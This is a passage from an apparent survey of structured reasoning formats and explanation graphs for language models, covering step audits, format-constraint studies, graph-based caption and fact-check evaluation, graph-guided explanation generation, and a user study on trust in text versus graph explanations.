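| Rules | points added up correctly | 20.3 | 26 | 48 |
| Formulas | result well formatted | 22.0 | 77 | 86 |
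| Formulas | arithmetic exactly right | 49.0 | 84 | 83 |

On the rules task, all four audits shown predicted errors (p < 0.05), and three others failed too rarely to show a significant difference. None of the audits on the formula task predicted errors. The arithmetic audit required exact equality, but the benchmark accepts answers within a margin, so a small rounding difference caused the audit to fail without making the answer wrong.

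A failed audit is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is right. The check on whether every rule was evaluated caught only about one in five of the wrong answers on the rules task, and more than half of the answers that passed it were still wrong. Skipping a rule may also not be what causes a wrong answer, since a complicated question might make a model both skip a rule and make other mistakes.

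Leng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can follow the prescribed steps but carry them out badly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from the same family, was an extreme case when they prompted it to use the format. On the rules task, fewer than 2% of its solutions failed the checks that each rule had one step of each kind, yet only 31.1% of its answers were correct. The trees in *ARCHE* also had a valid structure but mostly invalid steps.

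The audits make it very easy to check whether a model skipped a rule. To run the same check on free text, someone would first have to decide which sentences evaluate which rule. But the researchers did not audit the free-form model in any way, so their results do not show how much better structured checks are than alternatives such as asking another language model to look for skipped rules.

### Typicality audits

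Writing audits takes knowledge of the task, so Leng and colleagues also tried a statistical alternative. A typicality audit ignores what the steps contain and looks only at the sequence of their names. A statistical model learns which sequences are common, without being told which answers were correct, and the audit flags the unusual ones. In the simplest version, the probability of a sequence is the product of how frequent each step name is:

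*P*(sequence) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2) × … × *P*(step *n*)

If the names in a three-step solution make up 40%, 40% and 20% of all steps, the sequence scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032. More elaborate versions account for the order of the steps.

The researchers then compared the least typical third of the solutions with the most typical third. On the rules task, 32% of the least typical solutions were correct, compared with 57% of the most typical. On the formula task, where no handwritten audit had predicted errors, one of the elaborate versions separated a group of solutions that was 72% correct from one that was 97% correct.

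Solution length may explain much of this success. Each extra step multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long solutions look less typical, and they also tend to come from harder questions. The simplest version, which ignores order, worked about as well as some of the elaborate ones, which supports this explanation.

The method also did not fully transfer to Claude Sonnet 3.5. On the rules task, that model's most typical solutions were correct less often than its least typical ones (33% against 47% in one version), though the difference was not significant. Using typicality to choose which questions to give more attempts took around 40% fewer attempts than repeating every question equally, but neither approach was clearly better than answering each question once.

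### Comparing the trained model with its free-form twin

Leng and colleagues emphasise that their model beat other models of similar size by nearly ten points on the kinds of task it had trained on, but those models had not had the same training. The fairer comparison is with a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained in the same two stages but with free-form reasoning.

| Benchmark | Free-form (%) | Named steps (%) | Difference (points) |
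|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation, formulas | 75.9 | 83.6 | +7.7 |
| Medical calculation, rules | 38.4 | 43.2 | +4.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.5 | 90.9 | +0.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 77.0 | 75.2 | −1.8 |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 12.1 | 12.4 | +0.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.4 | 34.3 | −4.1 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 62.0 | 61.4 | −0.6 |
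| MMLU-Pro, biology | 71.8 | 69.9 | −1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 53.1 | 51.7 | −1.4 |
| PubMedQA (questions about medical research) | 71.4 | 76.2 | +4.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 59.9 | +0.8 |

The format made little difference overall. The overall advantage of named steps comes from the two medical calculation tasks, and without them the free-form model scores slightly higher, 59.5% to 59.0%. Named steps also raised the score on PubMedQA, but lowered it on five of the ten benchmarks.

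Even the gains on medical calculation may not come from the format, because the two copies of the model were trained on solutions from different sources. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 wrote all the worked solutions in named steps. The free-form solutions came from Claude Sonnet 3.5 for one set of puzzles and from the datasets' own answers for everything else, including the medical calculations. After the first stage of training, when the models had only imitated these solutions, the structured model led by 10.9 points on formulas and 11.5 on rules. After the second stage, when each model learned from its own attempts, the lead shrank to 7.7 and 4.8. One would expect the lead to shrink like this if better training solutions had produced part of it.

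The researchers also used the structured model's results to select mathematics problems for the second stage, which may have favored that model. Still, if the format substantially lowered scores, a large drop would probably have appeared somewhere in the table, and the biggest is 4.1 points.

### The debate over format constraints

Neither experiment settles whether fixed formats harm reasoning in general. The claim that they do became prominent with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, a way of writing labelled fields that programs can read. The formats were simple, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Kurt disputed the result in *Say What You Mean*, published on the blog of a company that makes software for structured output, arguing that the comparison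 between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing requesting a format with enforcing it. A developer can request a format in the prompt, and can also enforce it through constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next piece of text that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately, testing six models with publicly available weights on science, mathematics and logic puzzles in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from about 56% to 92%.

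Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only requested a format. But enforcing XML, another format with labelled fields, cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with remarks about how to solve the problem instead of solving it. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on JSON and that this training did not carry over to other formats.

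They also tested writing, which matters for explanations meant for people. Asking for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, lowered the quality scores of all five models by 5 to 16 points. Removing the notation before grading did not restore the scores, so the prose itself was worse.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend enforcement with a short proof. Suppose the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, and the format permits the correct answer. Blocking invalid text then redistributes its probability among the permitted options:

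probability of the correct answer with enforcement = *P* / *Z*

Here *P* is the probability of the correct answer without enforcement. At each step towards that answer, some share of the probability falls on permitted text, and *Z* is the product of these shares. Since *Z* cannot exceed 1, enforcement cannot make the correct answer less likely. If every answer takes one step, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and answers that break the format a total of 0.2, enforcement raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

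Their experiments with open models agree with the proof when the prompt is the same. The gains were largest when the format also excluded impossible answers, such as by requiring exactly four letters in a puzzle whose answer always has four. But the proof covers only the final answer. A format that also restricts the reasoning, as the axiom prompt did, may exclude good reasoning along with bad, and Nguyen and colleagues say its effect is unpredictable. Even forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped, lowered one model's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

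### Long formats and limited room

Asking for a format usually also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) uses a detailed prompt that asks for the same analysis as a long JSON format, but in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on 100 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Short free-form prompt (%) | Detailed prose prompt (%) | Long JSON format (%) |
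|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Fan concludes that requiring a format hurts a model's performance when the model is already near the limit of its ability, because formatting competes with reasoning. But much of Haiku's loss came from the cap on output length, which cut off 49% of its JSON answers. Quadrupling the cap raised its accuracy to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the cap and barely improved with a higher one, so its loss needs another explanation.

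The length of the format also mattered. In the same set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a single field for reasoning, close to its free-form result, and 36.3% with the long format. The evidence that the format does not affect strong models is weaker. Sonnet scored 93% in the first run of the long-format test, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated it. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the commercial service but did not establish this. The study also cites an earlier analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

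The studies agree more closely on a remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. In Fan's experiment, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting step significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine both steps in one reply by switching to the fixed format when the model produces a chosen signal.

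Letting a model reason first and then fill in a fixed format mostly works for a developer who only needs the answer in a particular field. It works less well for explanations, because a tree or a set of axioms filled in afterwards may not match the earlier reasoning. A model that reasons in named steps avoids this mismatch because the steps are its visible reasoning, although this doesn't prove that the answer depended on them.

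### Training, formality and task

Three differences could explain why the format hurt one model in the image experiment but not the one that Leng and colleagues trained, and the evidence is best for training. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 28.6% of the formula questions right in named steps and 56.4% when it reasoned freely, even though the structured prompt included two worked examples and the free-form prompt had none. About 30% of the structured solutions lacked the single step that extracts the patient's data. After training, the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that used the structured format beat the copy that reasoned freely on the same questions. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also suspect a lack of training, since developers rarely teach models to classify an image and write formal logic in the same reply.

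The formality of the format also matters, though apparently less for capable models. With named steps, a model can write the content of each step in ordinary language, whereas with axioms it must write every observation as a logical expression. In the image experiment, where no model had special training, scores fell by an average of 0.7 points with features, 1.5 with rules and 3.6 with axioms. But Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than a point even with axioms, so the notation is not an obstacle in itself.

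Whether a structure helps depends on the task. A medical score consists of rules to apply one by one, and named steps follow that order. Recognising a pet's breed from a few photographs has no such procedure, and a model may detect the likeness before it can name the features. Fan found a similar contrast within one model, Haiku. The long JSON format raised accuracy by 15 points on law questions, where it prompted the model to examine each option, and lowered it by 13 on physics, where each step depends on the one before. The triples-only classifier also lost far more accuracy on ANLI's detailed passages than on photo captions.

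No experiment has varied these factors separately. None of these researchers trained a model to write axioms, so Qwen3 VL 8B may have failed because it cannot reason in description logic or only because it had little practice writing it.

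## Turning free text into graphs, and graphs into free text

A developer who wants a checkable explanation can let the model write freely instead of making it reason in a fixed format, then use software to convert the finished text into a graph. A language model can also turn a graph into sentences. Either conversion may change the meaning.

### Scoring captions by their scene graphs

An early use of text-to-graph conversion was grading image captions. The captions "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five words in a row, so a word-overlap metric treats them as similar. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) proposed comparing the captions' scene graphs instead.

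A parser first works out the grammar of a caption. Nine rules then turn the grammar into objects, attributes and relations. For example, an adjective attached to a noun becomes an attribute of that object. The caption about the girl yields six propositions:

- *Objects:* there is a girl; there is a court.
- *Attributes:* the girl is young; the girl is standing; the court is a tennis court.
- *Relation:* the girl is on top of the court.

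The program compares these with the propositions from a new caption. The SPICE score is the F1 score of the matches, the same combination of precision and recall that Dalvi and colleagues used for entailment trees.

"A girl on a tennis court" has four propositions. Three match, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and the score is 2 × (3/4 × 3/6) / (3/4 + 3/6) = 0.6. The table compares this caption with two wrong ones, assuming the parser reads them all correctly.

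| New caption | Correct? | Matching propositions | SPICE | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A girl on a tennis court" (invented) | yes | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| "A young boy standing on top of a tennis court" (invented) | no | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" | no | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.60 |

SPICE ranks the only correct caption first, while BLEU-1 ranks it last. Changing "girl" to "boy" alters one of ten words but four of six propositions. SPICE is still strict about wording. It accepts synonyms but gives no partial credit, and the correct caption loses a match because SPICE treats "on" and "on top of" as different relations.

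Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on 15 entries in a 2015 captioning competition, together with human-written captions. Its scores for whole systems correlated with human judgements at 0.88, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. The advantage nearly disappeared for single captions, where, on a different measure of correlation, SPICE reached 0.45, CIDEr 0.44 and METEOR 0.42, while human raters correlated with each other at 0.73. SPICE is therefore useful for finding which of several systems produces better captions, but it is little better than older metrics for judging a single caption.

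A graph also makes it possible to score each kind of content separately. The top competition entry did slightly better than people on colours (0.063 against 0.055) but much worse on counting (0.033 against 0.095). All these scores are low, probably because the reference graph merges many human captions and no single caption can cover everything they mention.

The parser is a source of error. *Video Description* (2018) gives the example of "white dog swimming through river", where a parser may take "swimming" for the object and "dog" for its attribute. A perfect caption will then score very badly if the reference describes the same scene in other words. The choice of graph matters too. Anderson and colleagues first tried abstract meaning representation, a more general way to graph a sentence's meaning, and found that it worked poorly for captions.

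SPICE also ignores grammar, and *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020) repeats Anderson and colleagues' warning that a system could exploit this by getting the objects, attributes and relations right in badly formed sentences. The metric compares a caption only with reference captions, not with the image, so a true detail that no reference caption mentions counts as an error.

### Experts' and models' explanations as typed graphs

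Arguments have different parts from pictures, so they need a different kind of graph. *Beyond Verdicts* uses argument graphs to compare how experts and language models explain why a health claim is false. Each of its 84 claims cites a real study that does not support it. Reviewers for HealthFeedback, a fact-checking website, had already explained in ordinary sentences what was wrong with each claim. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B read each claim with the full study, gave a verdict and justified it in three to ten sentences.

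When a model correctly called a claim false, GPT-5 converted its explanation into a graph, and did the same with the expert's. An invented example shows the types of node. Suppose someone cites a study to claim that a vitamin prevents flu:

- *Context:* The study followed 40 residents of a nursing home.
- *Findings:* Residents who took the vitamin had fewer colds.
- *Premise:* Forty elderly people cannot show what happens in the general population.
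- *Fallacy:* Hasty generalisation, one of nine permitted types of reasoning error.

A second premise might be that the study recorded colds, not flu, which would lead to a second fallacy, false equivalence. The researchers split each graph into sub-graphs, one per type of fallacy, so this explanation would have two. They told GPT-5 to copy every passage word for word, which prevents it from improving an argument while converting it.

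A model's sub-graph counts as human-aligned if it names the same fallacy as one of the expert's sub-graphs and the corresponding passages are similar enough. Three language models rate the similarity from 0 to 5, and the combined rating must be at least 3. A sub-graph that matches nothing in the expert's explanation goes through three further checks:

1. *Grounding:* Does the study support what the sub-graph says? GPT-5 writes five questions about each passage and answers them twice, once from the passage and once from the study. One of the researchers compares the answers.
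2. *Relevance:* Do the passages address the claim?
3. *Sufficiency:* Do they justify the verdict that the claim is false?

The three language models score relevance and sufficiency from 0 to 2, and the researchers accept a sub-graph only if it is grounded and scores 2 on both. In one case, about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert had identified only a hasty generalisation. The model identified this too, but added that the claim left out relevant evidence. This addition passed all three checks, although it matched nothing in the expert's review.

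### What a single reference would have rejected

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that correctly called the claim false (%) | 74.6 | 73.4 | 44.6 |
| Claims with human-aligned reasoning (% of 84) | 32.1 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Number of sub-graphs | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Human-aligned (% of sub-graphs) | 19.0 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Not aligned, but passed all checks (%) | 62.7 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
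| Accepted in all (%) | 81.6 | 80.3 | 86.9 |
| Not grounded in the study (%) | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Grounded, but not fully relevant or sufficient (%) | 12.0 | 11.0 | 7.2 |

GPT-5 gave human-aligned reasoning for 27 of the 84 claims, Qwen3-32B for 13 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 7. These counts partly depend on how often each model reached the right verdict, since a claim with a wrong verdict has no reasoning to compare. GPT-5 also produced the most sub-graphs, which gave it more chances to match the expert on a given claim.

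The most important result is the difference between the 19.0% of GPT-5's sub-graphs that aligned with the experts' explanations and the 81.6% that were accepted. Of its 158 sub-graphs, 30 aligned and another 99 passed the checks, so using the experts' explanations as the only standard would have counted those 99 as wrong. A reviewer who has found one serious fault in a claim need not list the others, so a model can differ from the reviewer and still be right. Dalvi and colleagues' hand check of entailment trees found a similar but smaller difference, with the facts fixed in advance.

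The checks also separate two kinds of failure that a reference-based score would combine. About 6% of GPT-5's sub-graphs misreported the study, while 12% described it accurately but did not fully justify the verdict.

### How far to trust the graphs

The acceptance rates depend on a series of judgements, most of them by language models. GPT-5 built all the graphs, including those of its own explanations. Its graphs agreed strongly with a person's, but the researchers checked this only on explanations GPT-5 had written, not on those by the experts or the other two models.

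The format can also lose or distort reasons. GPT-5 had to drop any premise that fitted none of the nine fallacies, so a good objection outside the list would be lost. The fallacies also overlap. An objection to a sample of 40 nursing-home residents could count as a hasty generalisation or as a biased sample. If GPT-5 chose different labels for the expert and the model, two sentences with the same meaning would not match, and alignment would look too low. The similarity scale can also make alignment look too high. A rating of 3 covers passages that take different positions on the same point, so two statements that disagree might count as aligned.

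The three judges were the same models that wrote the explanations, so one of the three votes on each explanation came from the model that wrote it. Combining the votes limits the effect of one biased judge, but not the effect of a preference that all three share.

One author did the rest of the checking by hand. This author selected the experts' reasoning from the reviews and checked the grounding, knowing which model had written each explanation. The author then re-examined only the passages that had failed the grounding check, so the second look could raise the results but not lower them. The researchers put the increase at 5 to 19 percentage points, but their results show 12.0 points for GPT-5, 13.1 for Claude and 31.5 for Qwen, which is above that range.

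Without the second look, the researchers could have accepted at most 59.8% of Qwen's sub-graphs, not 80.3%. If the remaining sub-graphs had passed the other checks at the usual rate, they would have accepted about 53%, still five times the share that matched an expert. The case against using a single reference therefore holds even if the checks contain a good deal of error. The comparison between models is less certain because it is based on 84 claims and the researchers report no margins of error.

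The models may also have seen the reviews in training. On ten newer claims, 64.7% of GPT-5's reasoning was human-aligned, well above its rate on the main set. Memorisation would tend to make the rate lower on newer claims, but ten claims are too few to show whether the models had memorised the reviews.

More basically, a graph of an explanation records the writer's stated reasons, which may not be what caused the verdict. All three models called the false claims false more often when they were not given the study. GPT-5 did so 84.9% of the time without the study and 74.6% with it, though the prompts also differed. A model given the study may therefore have called a claim false from memory, or because it seemed doubtful, and then picked out faults in the study to fit that verdict. Its graph would be the same, and would pass the same checks, whether or not those faults led to the verdict.

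### Comparing explanations with each other

Text-to-graph conversion does not need a human reference if there are many explanations to compare. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, have four small open models answer each question three times in free text. Another language model turns each of the 12 texts into a graph of steps, and software merges steps that mean the same. Each fact receives a weight equal to the share of texts that contain it. The weight of a later step also depends on its premises:

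weight of a step = share of texts that contain it × average weight of its premises

If different texts support a step with different premises, the formula uses the strongest set. A step that appears in 8 of the 12 texts, with premises whose weights average 0.5, gets a weight of 8/12 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33. The method selects the answer with the greatest weight.

The 12 texts split evenly between two answers to one question about US tax law. The graph showed that both groups started from the same facts, and that the reasoning for the wrong answer included a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217, a step that only two texts contained. The method chose the correct answer, while a simple vote would have had to pick at random.

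Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, against 69.0% for a majority vote over the same texts. It used about four times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. That is a very small gain in accuracy for the extra tokens, so the main benefit is that a reader can see where two lines of reasoning diverge. However, the weights measure agreement, and models can agree on a mistake. Also, if the merging step treats two different steps as equivalent, the graph will show support that none of the models gave.

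### A graph of highlighted words

The opposite conversion starts with a graph and produces a free-text explanation. Ghosh and colleagues did this with scene graphs, but people had made those graphs without reference to the model's decision. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, build the graph from the words that seem to have influenced a prediction. Their system, G-TEx, is meant to combine the testable faithfulness of highlights with the readability of text. They set it up in four steps:

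1. They train a language model to predict only the label.
2. They use its attention weights to find the most important words in each input. In some versions, they look for important pairs of words or phrases, with one member from each half of the input, such as the premise and the hypothesis.
3. They make a graph in which the words are nodes and edges join the highlighted words.
4. They add a graph layer to a language model and train it to write a label and an explanation together.

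The graph layer sits three quarters of the way through the part of the model that reads the input. There, each word is a list of numbers. In the main version, the layer combines a word's own numbers, *h*ᵥ, with the average of its neighbours':

new *h*ᵥ = σ(*W* [*h*ᵥ, average of neighbours])

*W* is a set of values learned in training, and σ is a fixed function. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a woman asleep at home and the hypothesis describes a woman making a shushing sign. If "asleep" and "sign" were highlighted as a pair, the layer would mix information between the two words before the model wrote its explanation.

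The highlights come from the first model, but the explanation accompanies a prediction by the second. The two models were trained differently and may decide differently, so the graph is direct evidence only about the first. Yuan and colleagues show that removing the highlighted words affects the first model more than removing random ones, but this is a minimal test of the highlights.

### Fewer omissions, or fewer changed labels

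The researchers used an inserted-word test like that of Cheah and colleagues, with random adjectives and 16 altered versions of each item. Two measures count the failures. The first takes only the items whose label changed at least once, and gives the share with at least one explanation that left out the adjective. The second counts the same failures as a share of all items:

failures among all items = share of items whose label changed × failures among those items

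The table shows results for T5-large, a model with about 740 million parameters. In ComVE, the second dataset, the model must decide which of two statements goes against common sense. Lower figures are better.

| Version | e-SNLI: label changed (%) | e-SNLI: all items (%) | ComVE: label changed (%) | ComVE: all items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 47.7 | 17.7 | 92.4 | 69.0 |
| Words listed in the prompt | 43.6 | 14.7 | 93.3 | 68.9 |
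| Words as a graph | 33.8 | 11.1 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| Phrase pairs listed in the prompt | 42.9 | 13.2 | 89.9 | 79.7 |
| Phrase pairs as a graph | 33.3 | 10.1 | 89.6 | 76.4 |

On e-SNLI, the graph cut failures from 47.7% to about a third among items whose label changed. Listing the same highlights in the prompt helped much less, so the way the information enters the model matters. Whether the graph's structure matters is less clear. The single-word version connects every highlighted word to every other, so it shows which words are important but not how they relate, yet it did almost as well as the version with phrase pairs.

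On ComVE, by contrast, most of the gain came from labels changing less often. With words as a graph, the failure rate fell by 11.5 points among all items, but by less than 2 among items whose label changed. The same is true of the headline result, a 12.2-point reduction on ComVE with another model, BART-large. By the formula above, the share of items whose label changed fell from about 77% to 66%, which accounts for roughly four fifths of the reduction. A model is better if its answers don't change when someone adds a random adjective, but that doesn't make its explanations more faithful. When an adjective did change the label on ComVE, the explanations failed the test about nine times out of ten in every version.

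The pattern held for Llama-3.2-1B, a newer but small model. With words as a graph, the failure rate among items whose label changed fell from 45.1% to 31.2% on e-SNLI, but only from 87.2% to 84.3% on ComVE. On a third dataset, ECQA, T5 improved modestly, while BART failed on every item with or without the graph, so the test could not show a difference. One version with the graph also lowered BART's accuracy on ECQA from 56.9% to 44.4%.

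Readers noticed little difference. Three doctoral students rated 100 explanations from each version of T5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | e-SNLI: not redundant | e-SNLI: overall | ECQA: not redundant | ECQA: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 5.86 | 6.28 | 4.41 | 5.53 |
| Words as a graph | 5.80 | 6.06 | 4.27 | 5.20 |
| Word pairs as a graph | 5.95 | 6.37 | 4.82 | 5.61 |
| Phrase pairs as a graph | 5.92 | 6.26 | 4.67 | 5.63 |

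Single words made the explanations slightly worse, and word pairs made them slightly better. The students' agreement on overall quality was low (0.29 for e-SNLI and 0.18 for ECQA), so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. The version they rated also used a different graph layer from the one that produced the faithfulness results above. The largest gain was on ECQA, where word pairs made explanations less repetitive. Nothing suggests that readers would notice the improvement in faithfulness on e-SNLI, as expected if plausibility and faithfulness are separate qualities.

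### When the text no longer needs the graph

*GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to models that classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. It first scores how much each paper and each word contributed to a prediction. A program then lays out the important part of the network as a document, with linked papers as sections and subsections and a score after each word. GPT-4o-mini turns this document into an explanation. *GraphNarrator* selects the explanations that are short and best reflect the important words and the prediction, and uses them to train Llama-3.1-8B to write explanations itself.

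They then measured simulatability by whether a reader model could infer the predicted category from the explanation. On three networks, *GraphNarrator* scored 0.95 to 0.97, and GPT-4o, which saw the papers and the prediction but no importance scores, scored 0.82 to 0.95. The test is easy if the explanation names the category, as one printed example does in its opening. Human raters found *GraphNarrator*'s explanations easier to understand than GPT-4o's, by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and more informative about the network's structure, by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

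The importance scores seem to have contributed little. When Pan and colleagues left them out for one network, simulatability stayed at 0.97, and a measure of how well the explanation reflected the most important tenth of the words fell only from 0.418 to 0.402. For a new prediction, the finished system receives the input and the predicted category but not the scores, and writes the sort of explanation it learned to write in training. If the classifier reached a familiar answer for an unusual reason, the explanation would probably still give the usual reason.

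A graph is a better basis for an explanation when it comes from the computation that produced the answer. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, explain the recommendations of scheduling software, which finds the best plan that satisfies a set of mathematical constraints. A student might ask why a degree plan includes a course on cybersecurity and not one on computational finance. The system answers in five steps:

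1. It turns the question into a new constraint, that the plan must include the finance course instead.
2. It looks for a plan that satisfies this constraint and is as good as the recommended one.
3. If there is none, it finds a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together.
4. It puts each of these constraints into words with a template and links them in a "graph of reasons".
5. A language model writes the answer from the graph.

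The third step makes the reasons trustworthy. Take the constraints *x* ≥ 5, *x* ≤ 3 and *y* ≥ 0. The first two conflict, and removing either one ends the conflict, while the third plays no part. A minimal set contains only constraints whose removal would end the conflict, so every reason in the graph is necessary to the conflict it describes. In the course example, the answer might be that the cybersecurity course teaches something the student's chosen job requires and the finance course does not.

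Lera-Leri and colleagues report that language models gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors when they had the graph. Without it, they sometimes called an alternative plan impossible when it was merely worse. The guarantee covers only the graph, so the language model can still leave out or misstate a reason when it writes the answer. A problem can also contain several minimal conflicts, and the graph then gives only one of several correct explanations. The method needs explicit constraints to search, which a neural network that labels sentences or images does not provide.

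## How people judge AI answers when the reasons are shown as text or as a graph

Software can turn the same argument into text or a graph, so researchers can test which form helps people judge an AI's answer. *Graphionale* tested this in 2026 with 204 people. For each answer, GPT-5.4 wrote an argument map, a diagram in which statements support or oppose one another and lead to a conclusion. The system then turned each map into both a text and an interactive graph.

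One puzzle lists what a person did at each hour of the day and asks when they could have gone to the park. The text version has headings for the main conclusions and bullet points for the reasons, joined by words such as "because" and "however". In the graph, every statement has its own box, and the colour of a line shows whether one statement supports another or counts against it. Each box holds a short label, often a triple such as (5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty). Readers can point at a box to see the full sentence, and they can fold branches away. The designers added these features after ten people tried an early version. Some complained that there were too many boxes, and that reading boxes full of sentences felt like reading the text again.

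### Fifteen puzzles, five wrong answers

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Each group saw either verbal or visual puzzles, with the reasons shown as either text or graphs. The verbal puzzles came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests for language models, and involved timetables, the order of seven objects or a series of swaps. The visual puzzles came from I-RAVEN. Each shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the solver picks the option that completes the pattern.

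Each person worked through 5 easy and 10 hard puzzles. They gave their own answer, read the AI's reasons for its answer, and then kept or changed theirs. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 15 puzzles, one easy and four hard. The study measured trust calibration, meaning how well people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, in four ways:

- appropriate trust = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all answers
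- over-trust = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers
- under-trust = right answers rejected / all right answers
- error correction = wrong answers replaced with the right one / all wrong answers

Suppose someone accepts nine of the ten right answers and two of the five wrong ones, and correctly solves two of the three puzzles whose wrong answers they rejected. Their appropriate trust is (9 + 3) / 15 = 80%, their over-trust is 2 / 5 = 40%, their under-trust is 1 / 10 = 10% and their error correction is 2 / 5 = 40%.

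### Better on verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones

The table shows how many percentage points the results changed when people saw a graph instead of text. The exact figures are statistically significant. The figures marked "about" are derived from the study's regression coefficients and are not statistically significant.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | −16.5 |
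| Over-trust | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |

On verbal puzzles, the graph helped people notice and correct the AI's mistakes. The benefit was larger on hard puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. There was no significant benefit on easy puzzles, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong AI answer, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

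The graph did not clearly improve people's decisions overall. Even on hard verbal puzzles, appropriate trust rose by only 5.7 points (p = 0.064), partly because most of the AI's answers were right and the graph did not help people accept correct answers. If the small rise in people rejecting correct answers is real, the graph would improve decisions overall only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in six.

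The graph's effect also depended on how much readers said they enjoyed demanding thinking. Among those who said they did, the graph cut over-trust on verbal puzzles by 19.5 points, while it made no reliable difference for the others. Across both kinds of puzzle, greater enjoyment went with a larger drop in over-trust from the graph, but also a larger rise in under-trust.

People shown the graph made worse decisions than people shown text on both easy and hard visual puzzles. They rejected nearly two more of the ten right answers.

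### Ratings that went the other way

Participants then rated their experience on seven-point scales. On verbal puzzles, people with the graph were less satisfied than those with text (by 0.76 points), found it harder to use (0.72) and felt they had learned less (0.82). They found the task more demanding, although they didn't take longer. On visual puzzles, people with the graph were more satisfied (by 0.74 points), more engaged (0.99) and more likely to find the reasons helpful (0.68), even though they too reported more effort. They averaged 28.2 seconds per puzzle, compared with 36.7 for people with text.

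The researchers conclude that people preferred the format that served them worse, but each person saw only one format, and the ratings may partly reflect opinions of the AI rather than the format. On verbal puzzles, 22.8% of the people with graphs linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, compared with 5.9% on visual puzzles. One wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." Someone who catches more of an AI's mistakes has good reason to be less satisfied with it, so the graph may have received low ratings partly because it helped people catch mistakes.

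### Why the kind of puzzle might matter

According to the researchers, a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. A verbal puzzle consists of inferences, and the graph shows each one as a line that a reader can check. In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture. A reader who sees a box stating that the shapes on the left go from medium to small to large has to look back at the grid and keep both the grid and the graph in mind. Many participants asked for colours or highlights on the picture itself, including 12 of the 44 people who were shown text explanations and answered an open question.

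They also suggest that the graph made people feel they understood, so they did not check the reasoning, which would explain the shorter times. The results only partly support this. If the graph made bad reasoning look credible, over-trust should have risen most, but the significant change was in under-trust. People rejected more right answers, perhaps because they could not follow the graph and kept their own answer, which would also explain why they spent less time on it.

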